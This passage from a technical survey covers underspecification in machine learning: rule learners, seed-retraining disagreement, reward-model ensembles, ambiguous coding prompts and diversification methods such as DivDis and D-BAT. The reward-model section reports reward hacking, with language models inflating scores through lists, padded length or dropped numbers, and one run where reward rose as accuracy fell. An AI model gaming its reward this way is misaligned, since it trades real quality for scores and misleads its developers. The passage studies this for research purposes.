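Across 37 tasks and three cost functions, the ensemble was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than Popper's final hypothesis and added less than 1% to computing time. Nearly all of the gain came from one cost function, which minimizes false negatives before anything else. Accuracy improved by 11.8 points with that function, 0.5 with MDL and 0.2 with the errors-then-size cost. Minimizing false negatives first often led Popper to overfit, so earlier hypotheses from the same run did better on new cases. Saving several tied optimal hypotheses instead of one improved accuracy in only 7 of 111 comparisons, and the average gain across all 111 was 0.03 points.

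Voting doesn't reliably expose rivals either. When the form includes a field for agreement, Popper finds "the two agree" before the longer rule "both consent", so the ensemble never saves the rule the hospital wants. Now suppose the ensemble saves only the two tied rules from the earlier records. Each gets a weight of one half, which is enough for a "yes", so the ensemble permits the procedure whenever only one party consents. The even split would be a useful warning, but the prediction doesn't include the weights.

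### Where the search for rivals fails

Sometimes there are too many rules to list. With λ at 0.005 and ε at 0.15, Xin and colleagues found 10^12 good trees for a dataset on criminal reoffending, too many to hold in memory. TreeFARMS can draw a uniform sample from such a set, which shows what the typical tree is like but can miss a rare one that behaves differently. ASPAL generates every possible rule first, so it would not work for the space of 10^16 rules mentioned earlier.

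Recursive programs raise a more basic difficulty, because no algorithm can decide for every pair whether the two programs always give the same output. A solver can test two programs that take words as input on longer and longer words. If their outputs differ on any word, the programs are rivals. If the solver has found no difference after a week, there might still be one on a word it hasn't tried. Jha and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding loops. For cases where full verification is undecidable, Jha and Seshia define a weaker query that returns a counterexample if the verifier finds one and otherwise reports only that it found none.

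A missing predicate is harder to notice. Suppose the right rule is "permitted if both consent, or if it is an emergency and neither can be asked", but the form has no column for emergencies or for whether anyone could be asked. No solver can express that rule using the form's columns. The hospital might ask an ethicist about "neither consents", label it "forbidden" and receive a proof that no rival rule remains. The proof would be correct for the two recorded columns, but the surviving rule would wrongly forbid emergency cases in which neither could be asked. An ethicist who replies "it depends" has found a missing column, so the labeling process should allow that answer.

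### Rules that rely on a neural network

All of these methods start from symbols such as `patient_consents`. If the hospital has only recordings of conversations, today a neural network would usually turn them into symbols. Two networks with equal held-out accuracy might both recognize a clear "yes" but classify a hesitant nod differently. The rule "both consent" would then give different answers for the same patient. A search for rival rules would not reveal this, because both systems use the same rule.

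Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, combine a neural network with the rule learner Popper to classify molecules. The network assigns the broad chemical classes. For each of the most specific classes, the system uses either the network or a rule learned by Popper, whichever did better on validation data, and uses the rule if they tie. It ended up with rules for 314 classes.

The rule for pyrazoles requires two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond, in a molecule already classified as a diazole. The network supplies the diazole label, which the printed explanation marks "not verified". Pyridazine also has two nitrogen atoms joined this way, but its ring has six atoms and a diazole's has five. If the network misclassified pyridazine as a diazole, the rule would wrongly classify it as a pyrazole. A chemist could read the whole rule without finding the error, although the "not verified"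 mark would at least show where to look.

Current hybrids thus tend to lose much of what makes explicit rules attractive for safety. Using the rule learner to write a specification may be more promising. It would propose readable rules from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and people would use distinguishing cases to correct them. Developers could then train another system to follow the corrected rules. If that system is a neural network, they would still have to find out whether it follows the rules on inputs absent from both the training data and the tests.

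## Finding rival behavior in neural networks

Nobody can read a trained network's rule, but its behavior on a small form is easy to list. Fifteen yes-or-no inputs have only 32,768 combinations, and the hospital can run the network on all of them. Photographs and conversations have too many possible inputs to list. A list of one network's answers also doesn't show what other networks from the same pipeline would have done, and a solver can't search large networks for rivals the way it searches short rules. Researchers therefore look for rival behavior by retraining networks and comparing them, writing stress tests, deliberately training networks to disagree, or comparing what happens inside them.

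### Comparing retrained networks

The simplest check is to train the same pipeline several times with different seeds and run the resulting networks on new, unlabeled cases. Where two networks disagree, the pipeline can produce either answer. The check requires extra training runs and a supply of realistic cases, but no labels or access to the weights. If the networks are trained on the hospital's tied records, in which patient and family always gave the same answer, some will learn to follow the patient and others the family. They will then disagree on cases in which only the patient or only the family consents, and a doctor can label a few of those cases.

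Disagreement between networks can also be used to estimate how often they are wrong. If two networks each get 10% of cases wrong, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never fail on the same case. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate for several kinds of image classifier. When two networks differed only in starting weights or data order, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

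On average, the rate at which two training runs disagree provably equals the error rate of a single run if the ensemble of runs is well calibrated, meaning that its vote shares match the true frequencies. Take all the cases that a share q of the runs would label "permitted". Two runs picked at random disagree on such a case with probability 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these cases really are permissible, so a random run is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which also equals 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.9, both probabilities are 18%.

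Calibration fails when every run makes the same mistake. If all runs answer "forbidden" when neither party consents, q is 0 and so is the disagreement, whether or not the answer is right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate would be most useful, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Jiang and colleagues found that, for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the equality roughly held under most changes of image style. It did not hold when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The ResNet-50 copies described earlier also disagreed on far fewer ObjectNet images than they got wrong.

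*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a looser relationship that seems to hold more widely. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted data often rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data. When it does, agreement between networks on the two kinds of data follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can measure the agreement line without labels on the new data and use it to predict accuracy there. The paper does not claim that this always works. When it does, it predicts only average accuracy and doesn't show which of the networks' shared answers are wrong.

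### When every copy makes the same mistake

Comparing trained networks can miss a rival behavior entirely if the networks share a bias. The five transformers trained on the consent task all answered "forbidden" when neither party consented, so comparing them would not have revealed the agreement rule. In the earlier experiment, all hundred BERT copies got the same 526 ordinary test questions wrong.

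The problem has practical consequences for reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to produce better ones. People compare two responses to a prompt x, and the reward model r learns scores for which

probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt fits the comparisons equally well. This underdetermination doesn't affect how one model ranks responses, but it makes the median or lowest score of several models meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed it with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

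They then looked for disagreements that do matter. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The largest models picked the summary people preferred in 71.4% of held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, which makes them less useful for checking one another.

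Averaging the scores of five reward models selected better summaries than using one model. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the original language model's in 90% of cases when the five had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% when a typical single model was used. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons and might share the smaller ones' errors. Evaluation by a separate language model showed more cases in which extra training made the responses worse.

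The researchers also identified five habits that the ensemble failed to prevent. An assistant trained to be helpful put about 50% of its answers in list format. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favor them. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When a model was trained to write factually accurate summaries, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble scored the habit as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the original data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement can't help there, because the models give similar scores.

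Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that share most of their weights or merge several models into one, but sharing a pretrained model limited variety in the experiments above. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems using a panel of several models to judge each solution, instead of the correct answers. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator, but it ended in the same collapse, with the panel's reward still rising while accuracy fell.

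### Coding models that agree on one reading

Agreement among repeated samples from one model can mislead in a similar way. Several tools for AI-written code ask the user a question only when the sampled programs behave differently, on the assumption that vague instructions will produce such differences. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Their study concerns ambiguous prompts rather than training data that fit more than one rule, and each comparison uses samples from one trained model rather than several.

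One experiment used short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Models wrote ten programs for each task. On 50% to 73% of the rewritten tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs gave the same output on every test input. On 23% to 55% of tasks, all ten programs followed the same interpretation but failed the benchmark's tests, compared with about one in ten tasks with the original instructions. One original exercise asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

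A failed test doesn't always mean the model reasoned badly, since some of the altered instructions would not let any reader recover the intended program. But a careful programmer would notice the gap and ask. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, the system asked questions whenever its samples differed, and its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%. The success rate with the original instructions was 75.8%. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking.

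More samples make it likelier that a second reading will appear. If each sample has a probability ε of giving a different reading, k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^k. To keep that below δ, the developer needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so k is 59. After 59 agreeing samples, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a different reading is at most 5%. Ten agreeing samples bound it only at about 26%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that a 1% bound takes about 300 samples per task, at a cost of more than $391 for the 378 MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

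The same formula applies to retraining, with seeds in place of samples. Five transformers agreed on the consent task, so the chance that another seed would give a different answer could still be as high as 45%. More agreeing runs would lower that bound, but even a thousand wouldn't show that the shared answer is right, because the bound only covers whether another run would agree.

### Stress tests and the need to guess

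A stress test can expose a mistake that every copy makes, because the test's author knows the right answers in advance, but someone must first guess which difference matters. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place as treatment. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Nobody can tell this from the accuracy figures, but once someone suspects it, they can easily test for it by collecting X-rays of patients whom doctors have not yet treated.

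Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. A developer who had tested the BERT copies on everything except swapped subjects and objects might have concluded that the seed made little difference.

Optimization can expose some errors that nobody suspected. The reward models overvalued lists, and training the language model for higher scores amplified this error until the responses looked odd. The researchers still had to notice the pattern and write a program to count it. This approach finds only errors that raise the score. If a reward model wrongly gives good responses low scores, training will steer the language model away from them, so they won't appear in the output.

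### Training networks to disagree

Instead of waiting for different seeds to produce a rival, developers can make disagreement part of the training objective. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses a network with a shared body and several output parts, called heads, which each give their own answer. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L is the error of head fᵢ on the labeled examples, so every head has to fit them. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabeled cases from the new setting:

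I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b. It is zero when one head's answer says nothing about the other's. R keeps a head from meeting this goal by giving the same answer to every unlabeled case. The two λs set the weight of each part.

Suppose the labeled examples are the tied records again and the unlabeled cases contain all four combinations equally often. If the first head has learned "permitted if the patient consents", these are some of the options for the second:

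| Second head permits if | Fits the labeled records | Mutual information with the first head (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| the patient consents | yes | 1 |
| both consent | yes | 0.31 |
| either consents | yes | 0.31 |
| the family consents | yes | 0 |

The second term therefore pushes the second head toward the family's answer. Simply rewarding opposite answers could produce a head that always contradicts the first one, but such a head relies on the same information, so we learn nothing new from it.

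In the second stage, the system picks the unlabeled cases on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. These cases serve the same purpose as the distinguishing cases that a solver builds for a logic learner, but they must already exist in the unlabeled data. If the patient and family never disagree in that data, it contains no case on which the two heads would differ.

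Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every water bird in the training set appeared against water and every land bird against land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it handled worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using extra labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to ignore the background.

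Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains the first network normally, then trains a second with an added penalty on each unlabeled case:

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "permitted". The expression in brackets is the chance that they would give different answers. If the first network says 0.9, the penalty is 1.7 when the second also says 0.9 and 0.2 when it says 0.1. They prove that if two features predict the label equally well in training and the first network uses one of them, the second network will use the other, provided the unlabeled data contain the combinations that are missing from training. This is the hospital with the tied records.

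D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on handwritten digits whose color matched the digit in training but not in the test. On images of possible tumors from a hospital absent from the labeled data, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, or to 88.8% when the unlabeled images came from a different hospital than the test images. It made almost no difference on photographs of household and office objects. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabeled data can create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled records come from a hospital that uses a different form, the second network can learn to recognize the form and change its answers only on those records, without learning anything new about consent.

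The main later test of both methods is less encouraging. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the misleading feature matched the right answer in the unlabeled data. D-BAT worked best when the two never matched and DivDis when they matched half the time, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other match rates. The consent example shows why. If the unlabeled cases were all disputes between patient and family, "follow the patient" and "follow the family" would always give opposite answers. D-BAT would favor that pair, but DivDis would penalize it because knowing one answer would reveal the other, which maximizes their mutual information. A developer without labels can't easily tell how often the misleading feature matches the right answer.

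The network's own bias also matters. Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and the best combination varied with the dataset. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labeled data fixed and changed only the unlabeled images. With one set, a simple multilayer network using D-BAT scored 89% and a ResNet 57%. With the other, they scored 55% and 77%.

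Training more than two networks or heads did not help either. On a version of the bird task, D-BAT's best network scored 57.1% whether the researchers trained two or five. They also prove that, for n unlabeled cases with two possible answers, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, differ from one another on at least half of those cases, and do no better than guessing. So disagreement alone doesn't guarantee finding a good rival. If training does find one, it is because the network was already biased toward rules of that kind.

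*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) also uses disagreement as a warning. It trains heads to disagree on unlabeled data and treats the cases on which they differ as likely outliers that belong to none of the known classes. The method does not need to decide which head is right, but it can flag only the cases on which the heads have learned to differ.

### Looking inside

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, and inspecting how they work may reveal this before any new case does. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the vehicle. They used a heat map to show which part of an image most affected each head. On one training image, both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the answer should depend on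 the vehicle could choose the right head from that image alone. A heat map would help less with the original consent rules, since "both consent" and "the two agree" depend on the same two columns and differ only in how they combine them.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights themselves. They took the hundred BERT copies whose accuracy on swapped sentences had varied so widely, and mixed the weights of two copies at a time:

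θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from copy B to copy A. Along this line, the loss on ordinary held-out sentences stayed low between two copies that relied on shared words, and also between two copies that did better on the swapped sentences. Between copies of different kinds, the loss rose and then fell, as if the two sat in separate valleys.

To sort the copies without looking at the swapped sentences, the researchers calculated the height of the ridge for each pair, which is the largest value of

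L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. They took the highest ridge on any part of the line and grouped the copies that had low ridges between them. The groups matched the copies' performance on the swapped sentences much better than a common measure of how steep each valley was. The same method worked for networks that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Copies deep inside a valley tended to stay there as training went on, so a developer might be able to spot an unwanted strategy early.

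This is the clearest evidence that ordinary data can reveal a hidden difference in strategy, though the two groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so they weren't perfect rivals. The groups come without labels, and researchers still needed stress tests to find out which strategy each one used. If every copy had used the shortcut, they would all have fallen into one group. Juneja and colleagues also note that earlier studies of image classifiers almost always found a single valley, at least after matching corresponding neurons.

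Networks can also be rivals without a ridge of higher loss between them. The small consent network from earlier could end with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 or of 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the seed. Every weighted average of these two settings also fits the tied records, so the loss is zero all along the line between them. Yet the two networks give opposite answers when only the patient consents.

Researchers can use model stitching to look for the layer at which networks diverge. They run an input through the early layers of one network and pass the result to the later layers of another. If the combined network still works, the second network can use what the first computed. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together pairs of the same BERT copies, drawn from the ten that did best on the swapped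 sentences and the ten that did worst. They tested the combined networks on ordinary sentences. Joining two copies at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. In the last quarter of the layers, joining copies from different groups reduced accuracy sharply, while joining copies from the same group still barely reduced it. A statistical comparison of the copies' internal activity separated the groups at the same depth. The copies seem to process sentences in much the same way until near the end. However, Brown and colleagues knew the groups beforehand and did not test whether stitching could have discovered them.

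Two networks that stitch together well may still rely on different features, so a successful stitch is weaker evidence than a failed one. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together networks that had very different biases, as well as networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. They also got good results by feeding clustered random noise into the later layers of an image classifier.

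*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces part of the problem to the way researchers fit the connection between the two halves. Fitting it only to produce the right final answer is too lenient, because the connection can exploit quirks of the later layers. Requiring identical activity at the join is too strict, because some of that activity has no effect later on. The paper proposes matching the activity in all the layers from the join to the one before the output. It also argues that standard stitching ignores invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. The rival networks for the tied records differ in their invariances: one network's answer doesn't change with the family's decision, and the other's doesn't change with the patient's. Seeing this difference requires changing one decision and leaving the other alone,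 which creates a case that the records don't contain.
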